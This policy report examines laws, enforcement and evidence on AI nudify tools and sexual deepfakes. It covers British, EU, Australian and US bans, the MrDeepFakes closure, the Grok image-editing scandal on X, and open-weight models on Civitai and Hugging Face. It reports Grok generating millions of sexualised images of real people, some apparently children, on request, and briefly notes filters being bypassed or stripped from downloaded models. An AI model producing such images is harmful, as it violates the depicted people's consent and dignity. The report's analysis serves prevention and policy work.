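Closing a nudify service could prevent thousands of images, whereas removal duties deal with one image at a time, after someone has made it. Britain and the European Union both banned nudify tools in 2026, and regulators, city lawyers and suppliers had already pushed some services offline. Nobody has yet shown that these measures reduced the number of people targeted.

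### Laws against the tools

These laws matter to developers of open-weight models because people can use a model for abuse even if its developer never intended that. The table shows how each law treats general-purpose models, and whether it protects developers who take precautions and researchers who test for misuse.

| Law | Maximum penalty and status | Does it cover a general-purpose open-weight model? | Are precautions a defence? | Does it protect safety testing? |
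|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, nudification tools | 3 years in prison; in force since June 2026 | Probably not | Yes, if the defendant proves "all reasonable steps" | Only for crime prevention, intelligence agencies and Ofcom |
| UK, tools for making CSAM | 5 years in prison; not in force by late August 2026 | Not unless someone adapts it to make CSAM | No, but not knowing what the tool was can be | As above, plus testers whom ministers authorise |
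| EU AI Act | €35 million or 7% of turnover; applies since 2 December 2026 | Weights alone, probably not; a complete system, possibly | In effect, because the law requires adequate safeguards | Mostly, before release |
| Australia, online safety standard on CSAM | A$49.5 million; in force since December 2024 | It covers services and model hosts, not weights as such | In effect, because the standard requires them | No |
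| Tennessee | Criminal offence; passed in 2025 | Probably not | None known | None known |
| Arkansas | Civil action by the attorney general; passed in 2025 | Yes, if someone used it for abuse | Yes, "reasonable safeguards" | None known |
| Minnesota | Ban on offering the service; passed in May 2026 | Probably not | None known | None known |

### Britain's ban on nudification tools

In England and Wales, it is now a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a generator can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights. If a company commits the offence, managers who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen are guilty too.

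According to the Home Office's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), prosecutors must show that the defendant made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for generating intimate images. Those circumstances presumably include how the maker advertised the tool and what it does by default. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the maker intended.

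An ordinary image model probably passes this test, because a reasonable person would think its developer made it for pictures of all kinds. Add-on weights trained to undress people clearly fail it. It is harder to predict how a court would treat an open-weight photo-editing model whose developer knew from tests that it would undress anyone and released it without safeguards. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) write that the offence will capture all intimate image generators, including AI models, even those used for consensual images.

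Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. The owner of a hosted model can show that it blocked requests and banned users, but the developer of an open-weight model can only point to what it did before release, such as filtering the training data. A prosecutor might reply that hosting the model instead of releasing its weights was also a reasonable step. If a court accepted that argument, the defence would give little protection to anyone who releases weights.

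The offence also covers people who adapt a tool without supplying it to anyone. A man who trains add-on weights at home to make fake nude images of his colleagues could face three years in prison for the weights, although only a magistrates' court could try him for the images of adults he makes with them.

Possessing a nudification tool that somebody else made is not an offence. An amendment in the House of Lords would have made it one, but the minister objected that it would not target the people who provide the tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. That objection supports punishing suppliers, but it is a weak reason to exempt users. If the police find a nudify model on someone's computer but no images, they may have nothing to charge that person with.

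A website that stores users' files, such as a model host, commits no offence if it did not know a file was a nudification tool and promptly removes it on finding out. The offence therefore gives hosts a strong legal reason to act on reports but little reason to search for such files themselves.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for authorised organisations that test whether a technology can produce illegal material. The defence can cover making a sexual deepfake of an adult, but the list of offences it can cover omits making or adapting a nudification tool. An authorised laboratory could therefore lawfully generate test images and still risk prosecution for fine-tuning a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

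The laboratory could argue that no reasonable person would think it had adapted the model for making intimate images. But researchers shouldn't have to rely on that argument, because developers need to know how well their safeguards withstand fine-tuning before they release any weights. Ministers can add the offence to the list without a new Act, and should do so.

### Models adapted to make child sexual abuse material

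The separate British offence for tools that make CSAM is stricter because it covers possession as well as making and supplying. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides no reasonable-steps defence. Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A person who receives an unsolicited tool also has a defence against a possession charge if they do not keep it unreasonably long.

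The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The offence is aimed at people who train an ordinary model on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child, some of whom sell the results. The IWF found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims of sexual abuse.

Several peers thought the offence was too narrow. In a debate on 2 March 2026, published in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), one pointed out that the bill did not address general-purpose models that users could easily manipulate into producing the same images. Baroness Kidron proposed that companies should have to assess whether their services could be used to make CSAM, and to reduce any risk within 14 days. She complained that the government's testing clause allowed companies to check but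 did not require them to.

Another peer asked what standard these assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a superficial one. The minister asked Kidron to withdraw her proposal in favour of a government amendment that would bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. She replied that officials had told her the amendment would cover only chatbots.

Kidron was right that permission to test is not enough, but a 14-day deadline suits only hosted models. Developers cannot repair open-weight models after release, so the duty would have to apply before then.

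### The European ban and open weights

The EU ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament had approved it as part of a wider package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The text prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel clause covers CSAM.

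In practice, the EU ban depends on a system's safeguards, although its literal wording could cover almost any capable image generator, since most could produce a sexual deepfake. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may put a system on the EU market only if it has adequate technical protection, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the ban extends beyond systems designed to make these images. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* adds that the ban works differently for providers and for deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else supplied.

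Both of Kitson's examples suit hosted systems, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove such safeguards. If regulators consider a safeguard adequate only when users cannot remove it, few open-weight image systems are likely to qualify.

Developers who publish only weights can argue that the ban does not apply to them. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which also needs components such as a user interface. On this reading, the ban applies to whoever builds a nudify app from the weights. The argument is weaker if the developer also supplies a working program. An open-source licence does not help, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

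European testers are better protected than British ones. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. After release, researchers can avoid the ban on intimate images by using pictures of people who do not exist, or of adults who have explicitly consented. Orrick notes that the CSAM ban is subject to a "without right" defence in national law, so protection for CSAM testing may vary between countries.

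The digital rights network EDRi supports action against this abuse but thinks lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi also objects that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits. A nudify service based in Europe could therefore try to stay within the law by blocking European visitors and selling to everyone else.

### Australian and American rules

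Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces a standard that requires image-generating services and sites that distribute models to act against CSAM. A developer who only uploads weights to someone else's site probably does not count as a service under the standard, but the site does. The standard does not exempt testers from the criminal law on CSAM. In September 2025, the Australian government also promised to restrict access to nudify tools more generally, but it is unconfirmed whether that plan has become law.

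In the United States, Tennessee's law covers tools *designed* for abuse, while Arkansas's covers tools *used* for it. Ding and colleagues observe that a nudify app nobody has used yet could therefore break the law in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. Tennessee also punishes people who knowingly possess such a tool.

Minnesota's law probably does not apply to a general-purpose model. But it bars the owner of a service from letting users "access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image, and the word "download" might extend the ban to a site that offers a ready-made nudify program built on such a model.

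### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed on 4 May 2025, before most of these laws existed. It had more than 650,000 users at the time. According to its closing notice, quoted by Ding and colleagues, a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good, and a loss of data made it impossible to continue. The notice did not name the provider or explain why it withdrew. The House of Representatives had voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act six days earlier, which may have had some influence, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

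The site was also a market where people commissioned deepfakes and a forum where makers helped each other. The developers of a popular face-swapping program sent users there for technical support. Closing the site removed years of advice and business contacts along with the videos.

It may be unusual for the loss of one supplier to close a site permanently. If the operators of MrDeepFakes had kept a full copy of their data, they could have rented another server. A nudify service needs only a model, a web page and a way to take payments, so its operator can rebuild it under a new name far more easily than the operators of MrDeepFakes could rebuild a community.

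Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on other deepfake sites did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed. MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrity targets, whereas the message board that Cui and colleagues studied has no such rule and is free to use. If former members moved there, some of the abuse may have shifted from celebrities to classmates and coworkers. But we can't tell how many of the board's users came from MrDeepFakes, because the board is anonymous and Cui and colleagues began collecting posts almost nine months after the closure.

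### Legal action against nudify services

Regulators, city lawyers and a technology company have also acted against the services directly. The figures below come from the authorities that brought the cases, except for the one on advertising.

| Action | Result | Traffic before | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco sues the operators of 16 websites, August 2024 | Ten sites offline or unavailable in California by June 2025 | 200 million visits in six months | Unknown |
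| Meta sues a Hong Kong company over advertisements, June 2025 | No known court ruling | About 90% of visits came from Facebook and Instagram | Unknown |
| Australia's eSafety warns a British-based provider, September 2025 | Provider withdraws three services from Australia in November | About 100,000 Australian visits a month | Unknown |
| Italy's data protection authority issues an order against one service, October 2025 | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | Unknown | Unknown |

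In the Australian case, students had used the provider's services to make sexual images of schoolmates. Blocking Australian visitors probably made this harder for other students, but anyone who disguised their location could get around the block, and it did not protect girls in other countries. Britain had no offence against such tools at the time. Since June 2026, its police have been able to prosecute a British company that supplies them, so a provider like this could now face charges at home as well as losing a foreign market.

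San Francisco's city attorney used existing laws against unfair business practices and sexual deepfakes to pursue nudify operators, one of which agreed to stop and pay $100,000. That payment may not deter others much. Indicator estimated that 85 nudify sites together earned about $36 million a year, an average of roughly $424,000. The settlement was about a quarter of that average, although the largest sites probably earn far more than the smallest.

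Meta accused the Hong Kong company of repeatedly evading its ad checks. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 ads for the company's services on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. He also estimated that 90% of visitors to these services came from Facebook and Instagram, so Meta could have cut off most of this traffic without a lawsuit by rejecting the ads. The suit might still help if it deters other companies from opening new ad accounts each time Meta closes their old ones.

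The Italian authority could act without a law against nudify tools because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data under European law. But the company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian regulator has little power to enforce its orders.

### The suppliers and shops behind the services

Gibson and colleagues made the first systematic study of nudify services, examining 20 websites. The main result, as Cui and colleagues summarise it, is that a user needs only a photograph and a click to make a nude image, and that some sites will also show the person in a sexual position. Ding and colleagues cite the study as evidence that customers pay by card or in cryptocurrency.

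This shows that the services depend on payment companies but would not necessarily close if they lost card payments. A determined customer could switch to cryptocurrency, but a 15-year-old with a prepaid card might not. Losing such impulsive customers would reduce a site's income.

Indicator's larger audit better shows how few suppliers are involved. Most of the 85 sites relied on Amazon or Cloudflare, and Google's sign-in button worked on 53. Withdrawing hosting would interrupt a site until it found a replacement. Removing the sign-in button would do less, since sites can register users by email, but it would take away a familiar logo that makes them look respectable.

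In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, asking them to find and exclude sellers of nudify tools without waiting for reports. They complained that sellers were displaying the companies' logos. In a separate letter, they asked Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to steer people away from these tools in search results. Neither letter was a court order, and no figures show how many sellers lost their accounts or how many fewer people found the sites.

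Search engines have helped people find deepfake sites. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches for deepfakes of 100 public figures, and more than 99% returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. Another audit found that searches for nudify services on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one within the first 20 results.

App stores have also offered these tools. In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Apple and Google removed dozens of them after press coverage.

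The number of downloads greatly overstates the number of abusers, because it covers every app that could undress someone, and many people may have used these apps only to edit ordinary pictures. Revenue averages just 17 cents per download. Still, the stores made it easier for curious people to try undressing someone they knew. Apple and Google lose little by removing the apps. Both companies take a share of app revenue, which may explain why they acted only after journalists asked.

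### What the traffic figures can show

Total traffic figures don't clearly show whether the actions worked, because they cover different numbers of sites and some count visits while others count visitors. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. San Francisco's figure for early 2024 works out at about 33 million visits a month to 16 sites. Indicator's audit, published in July 2025, found an average of 18.5 million visitors a month across 85 sites.

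These figures don't establish that traffic fell. San Francisco's number counts visits, and one person can make several, so it can't be compared with the other two. Graphika and Indicator also tracked different lists of sites, and neither total includes people who used a chat bot instead. Graphika found that links promoting nudify services on sites such as Reddit and X increased by 2,000% in 2023, so demand was probably growing quickly before any of these actions. Traffic in 2025 might have been higher without them.

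We know even less about what happened after the tool bans. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU as the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Regulators had barely had time to open a case by then, so this isn't evidence that the ban has failed. If the same sites are still available in mid-2027, that will be a much more serious criticism of the ban.

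### Whether closing services is futile

The argument that closures are futile rests on how easily operators and users can switch to alternatives. Ding and colleagues compare current efforts to whack-a-mole because when one app disappears, another replaces it. An operator can register a new address, and a foreign company can ignore a court. Users can turn to general-purpose chatbots, some of which have produced pictures of real women in bikinis, or return to image models they have already downloaded. Cui and colleagues found that open-weight models were behind most of the videos and many of the images on the message board, so closing every nudify site would leave that supply intact.

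The board also lets people get an image without a tool of their own. A user posts a photograph, and a stranger makes the deepfake, often for free. A small group makes many of these deepfakes, and one person made 780 of the items in the study.

Closures can still reduce abuse if many users of nudify services are not determined enough to look elsewhere. A schoolboy who would have used an app on impulse may not bother to run an open-weight model or ask a stranger on a message board to make the image. Running a model takes some patience and a suitable computer. Cui and colleagues estimate that a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a video model 24, which is more than many home computers have. Posting a classmate's photograph on a message board takes no equipment, but he would have to wait for a stranger to respond and trust that person with the evidence.

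The advertising figures support this reply. If about 90% of one service's visitors came from Facebook and Instagram, most of them were probably not looking for it. People who respond to an advertisement seem more likely to give up when it disappears than people who have spent years on a deepfake forum. The closure of MrDeepFakes may also have had so little visible effect because its members were committed enough to find a new site.

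The futility argument is therefore stronger for forums than for nudify services. It is also incomplete, because closing an app protects people if some of its users don't find another. Cutting off advertising, app-store listings and card payments looks more promising than pursuing operators one by one, because a few large companies control these services and have offices where regulators can reach them.

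That is a reasonable prediction, but the evidence for it is indirect. For the actions against services, including those by app stores, the evidence shows only that enforcement took place. There are no measurements of the effects of the tool bans or the letters to payment and search companies. Only the closure of MrDeepFakes has a comparison, and it is evidence against a large reduction in deepfake activity on the sites studied.

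The EU ban could provide better evidence because it applies in some countries and not in others. Researchers could track visits to all known nudify services, including new addresses and chat bots, from EU countries and from similar countries outside the EU. If visits fell much more in the EU countries, the ban would probably explain some of the difference. Researchers would also need to survey teenagers in both groups of countries every year, because a user who switches to a model on his own computer is no longer counted in the traffic figures but can still target the same girl.

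## Restricting a hosted image generator: the Grok case

To close a nudify service, regulators have to find its operator or persuade its suppliers. With Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, one company controlled the model, the accounts and the site where the images appeared. In early January 2026, after users prompted Grok to post millions of sexualised pictures, the company restricted Grok's image feature twice within a week. The share of such pictures among Grok's public images fell sharply, but the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

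### One public message

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok and also owned X. Anyone on X can address the chatbot's account in a public thread, and it replies there. In December 2025, xAI introduced image editing. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture beneath it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* explains that making such an image and posting it had previously been separate steps.

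Most people who mentioned Grok were replying in threads that someone else had started. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts mentioning the chatbot from the last week of December and New Year's Day. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

Use of Grok's image generator surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a 14-fold increase. Both totals include harmless pictures.

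### How many images were sexualised

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised. Scaled up to the total of about 4.6 million images, this gives roughly 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 such images.

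Sampling error could shift the larger estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture.

The definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling. The CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not establish whether the person had consented, and many of these images would not meet a legal definition of an intimate image. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and were deliberately conservative, which partly explains their lower figure.

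Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | How they classified images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | An AI model sorted 20,000 images; a manual check covered 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
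| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted sorting of 20,000 random images | 65% sexualised, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; reporters checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised images of women, 1.8 million |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Analysis of images posted over 24 hours | About 6,700 an hour |

These figures differ. The CCDH's estimate averages about 11,400 images an hour, well above Oh's rate, even though it covers two days before the surge. Oh may have used a narrower definition or missed some posts. The figures for children also differ. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire who appeared to be 18 or under. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images, not the CCDH's 23,000, but most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge.

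Even Oh's lower rate comes to about 160,000 images in one day. She found that the other top five websites for such content averaged 79 an hour. That comparison covers only publicly visible images, so it cannot show that Grok made more than the nudify services, which deliver their images privately.

### The restrictions in order

| Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers |
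| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and a further block by country |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January to 1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia lift their blocks in turn |
| By 19 March | xAI limits the image generator in the separate app and website to paying subscribers |

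xAI presented the limit to subscribers as a way to stop anonymous abuse. Payment makes a user easier to identify and makes a new account more expensive after a ban. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris non-profit that published Bouchaud's report, objects that X was making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. The objection is fair, because a subscriber could still do everything that had caused the scandal.

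The block on editing pictures of real people applied to subscribers as well. According to DW, X also stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that was illegal. One such place was Britain, where a ban on creating sexual deepfakes was about to take effect. TechSpot reports that X cited this law as the reason for the block there. The law may therefore have prevented some images without any prosecutions. But the block depended on the user's location, so users in countries without one could still request such images of British women.

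The three national bans lasted between five days and about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after receiving promises of better safeguards, so the bans may have been more useful as pressure on xAI than as protection. No one appears to have measured their effect on the number of images.

### What researchers found on X afterwards

Subscribers made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' sample before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

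We can use these figures to roughly estimate the fall in sexualised images. We assume that nobody subscribed in response and that existing subscribers kept making as many images as before. For every 100 images posted earlier, about 53 of them sexualised, there would now be 22, at most two of them sexualised. The number of sexualised images would therefore have fallen by about 96%. The true fall was probably smaller, because some people will have paid to keep using the feature.

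The share had already fallen by the time X announced its block on editing real people. X may have introduced filters before it announced them, and the trend may also have been fading. But fading interest can't explain why, after the announcement, Grok stopped producing most of the bikini pictures that users still requested. Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

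*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* provides the best later measurement, covering 19 February to 27 March. The researchers used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 still had retrievable pictures. In about 3% of those 50,041, Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. The daily share varied, with one peak slightly above 6%, but the abuse continued throughout the five weeks.

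The 53% and 3% figures do not show that abuse fell, because the first includes images of anyone in minimal attire, while the second includes only cases with an explicit request. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. They asked X for data in late 2025 under a European law that gives researchers access, but X refused.

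Only about 5% of the confirmed cases involved a request specifically for swimwear, the kind of edit that had made the scandal famous. Most involved other changes to clothing. This suggests that X had blocked the best-known requests more thoroughly than other abusive ones.

### The separate app and other tools

The January restrictions on X did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025. The results there could be much more explicit than anything the chatbot posted on X. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the IWF found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

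AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders cannot sample private conversations, so this doesn't show what most people used the app for. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) dates the analysis to mid-January, so explicit images were still available from the same company while X was announcing its restrictions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the problem persisted long afterwards.

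Some of the fall on X could therefore come from users moving to Grok's own app, the easiest alternative. Users could also turn to other chatbots, nudify services or open-weight models. No one has tracked users from X to other tools, so the size of this movement is unknown.

Cui and colleagues began collecting posts from the message board they studied on 27 January, less than two weeks after X's second restriction. At Oh's rate, Grok had produced as many sexualised images in under four hours as they found on the board in 41 days. The board can therefore have replaced only a tiny part of Grok's former output, though the board's images were generally more explicit. Cui and colleagues have no figures from before the restrictions, so it is unclear how many of the board's users came from X and how many were already there.

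There is also reason to expect that many users would not switch. Posting an altered picture under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of her followers, which a private tool does not do by itself. A user who moved to the app might still make the image, but fewer people would see it unless he also posted it.

Public sexual deepfakes on X fell after it restricted Grok, but without a comparison, we can say only that the restrictions may have reduced harm. That is still a better grade than any earlier measure received, though it applies only to public images on X. The total number of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, including those from the app, is unknown.

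### The investigations

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. By 14 October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography without verifying their age. X then changed its system, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The article also cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

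The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. AI Forensics warns that this law did not cover Grok's separate app and website, so the abuse could continue there even if regulators put pressure on X. As of early December, neither Ofcom nor the Commission appears to have issued a final decision.

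French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Authorities in California and data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland also opened investigations. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Several people, including three teenagers from Tennessee, have sued xAI, saying that Grok users had made sexual images of them.

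X introduced its main restrictions within days of the first investigations. The threat of penalties probably contributed, and the publicity and national bans may have too. This report counts the investigations only as enforcement activity.

### The controls that need a server

X could restrict Grok in January because every request went through the company's computers. The table compares X's options with those of a developer whose model people have already downloaded.

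| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Request check | The company refuses the request | The user can delete the filter |
| Output check | The company inspects the picture before releasing it | The user can delete the filter |
| Account limits and bans | The company charges, suspends or excludes users | There is no account to suspend |
| Country block | The company refuses requests from a country | The developer cannot see where copies run |
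| Later patch | The change reaches everyone at once | Users can keep the old version |

Request and output checks can run on a private computer, but they then depend on the user's cooperation. The other controls need a server or some other continuing power over the user. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a developer has practically no way to enforce a licence that forbids abuse once people have the weights, so a licence can't replace these controls.

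A hosted service can also compare the original photograph with the edited one. A request to change an outfit may look innocent, and a picture of someone in revealing clothes may be lawful, but the harm becomes clear when the comparison shows that the user started with an ordinary photograph of someone else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* used an openly available AI model to make this comparison. The model missed few cases in a validation sample, but more than two-fifths of the conversations it flagged were not abusive. If X had used it to block images before publication, it would have wrongly stopped about 2% of non-abusive image conversations. That seems acceptable for preventing most of the abuse, though users would have looked for ways around the check.

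Account bans also look promising. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had banned every user after their first case, and none had returned under another name, 687 cases (45%) would not have happened.

Hosting did not protect anyone until the company used these controls. OpenAI's hosted DALL-E 2 apparently escaped large-scale abuse, although researchers later got some sexual content past its filters. Grok was also hosted, but it produced millions of sexualised images before X imposed its first serious limit. The comparison suggests that a hosted model with weak safeguards can be as dangerous as an open-weight one, and for a time more dangerous, because users don't have to install it and it can publish to a huge audience.

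xAI could still correct its mistake because it hosted the image editor. If it had released the editor as open weights in December, X could have stopped its own account from posting the pictures, but neither company could have taken the editor away from people who had downloaded it.

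## How much abuse comes from open-weight models, and what model hosts can do

Nobody can restrict a downloaded open-weight model the way xAI restricted Grok, so it matters how much of the abuse comes from such models. On the one message board where researchers have measured this, users made most of the sexual deepfakes with open-weight models. No comparable figure exists for nudify services or private chat groups. Model hosts can make abusive models harder to find, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. After Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people in 2025, users put thousands of them on Hugging Face.

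### Which models made the images on one message board

The board that Cui and colleagues studied is part of 4chan, an anonymous forum. To identify the models behind its 24,105 sexual deepfakes, they used a commercial detector from Hive. The detector lists the models that may have produced an AI image, each with a confidence score. The researchers credited each image to the model at the top of the list. For videos, they ran the detector on five random frames and took the majority result.

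| Material | Items | Most common sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic images | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, HunyuanVideo 7.3% |
| Real photographs altered to remove clothing | 2,363 | Not traced |

All four model families are open-weight. Together they account for about 13,900 items, or 58% of the items in the study. The true share could be higher, because the detector often misclassifies altered photographs as real and so cannot trace them.

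Nobody knows how often these attributions are wrong. Cui and colleagues chose the detector because an earlier study had found it the best automated tool for telling AI images from real ones, but they report no accuracy figure for the harder task of naming the model. The 58% would be wrong if the detector mistook images from hosted models for images from open-weight ones, though confusing two open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, would not affect it. Some of the Wan videos may also come from a hosted service, since people can pay to use recent versions of Wan that way.

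The model files that users shared support the result without relying on the detector. Of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that the board's users linked to, 35.9% were based on SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, and 29.5% on Flux.

The board probably overstates the overall role of open-weight models in sexual deepfakes. People go there to find someone who can make an image for them, and those who answer tend to run their own models. Just 61 regular makers posted a fifth of the items, and 17 of them gave others technical advice. The mix of models may be different for nudify services and for the phone apps and Telegram bots in the South Korean court cases. Hosted models can also dominate for a time, as Grok did around New Year 2026.

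The choice of model also varies by target. Users made 36.4% of the synthetic images of celebrities with SDXL, but only 18.2% of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to add-on weights that reproduce one person's appearance, which users mostly make for celebrities. They found 864 such files among the sexual models shared on the board, and 98.6% depicted famous women. Someone who targets a classmate can instead give a single photograph to a general-purpose video model such as Wan, which users chose for 70.7% of the videos of non-celebrities. A host that deletes models of named people therefore protects celebrities much more than classmates, although celebrities made up less than half of the board's targets.

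### Ten video models compared

Kamachee and colleagues looked for similar patterns across several websites. In October 2025 they chose ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They searched for each on Civitai, on a site that archives Civitai's models, and on six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content. The table shows the four families they consider disproportionately popular for sexual videos. The first figure is each family's share of sexual results, and the figure in brackets is its share of other results.

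| Model | Reddit searches | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Wan is the only model with a larger share of the sexual results in every column. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video have a larger share in just one column each, so the evidence that people favour them for sexual videos is weak.

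These figures count search results, and a short name like Wan can match unrelated posts. Kamachee and colleagues also had to assume that people make sexual deepfakes with the same models they use for sexual videos in general, because searching for deepfakes directly would have raised legal and ethical problems. The 4chan study supports that assumption for Wan.

All ten families are open-weight, so their shares don't measure how much hosted models contribute. When Kamachee and colleagues added Grok's video generator to the Reddit searches, it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results. They collected those figures in November 2025, before the scandal over Grok's image editing.

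### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

The best count of models that depict real people dates from before Civitai banned them. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models with Civitai's "celebrity" tag, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Uploaders added nearly 2,400 in December 2024. In a closer check of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants, 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face.

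Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. An uploader could stay within the rules by advertising a model with innocent example images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but demand for them to make sexual images was probably higher than that figure suggests, because the rules discouraged uploaders from being open about that use.

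In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The payment processors probably mattered more, because Civitai sells credits to its users and needs a way to take their money. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law that month, deals with sharing images and does not mention models. Several earlier news reports of abuse through Civitai had not led to such a ban.

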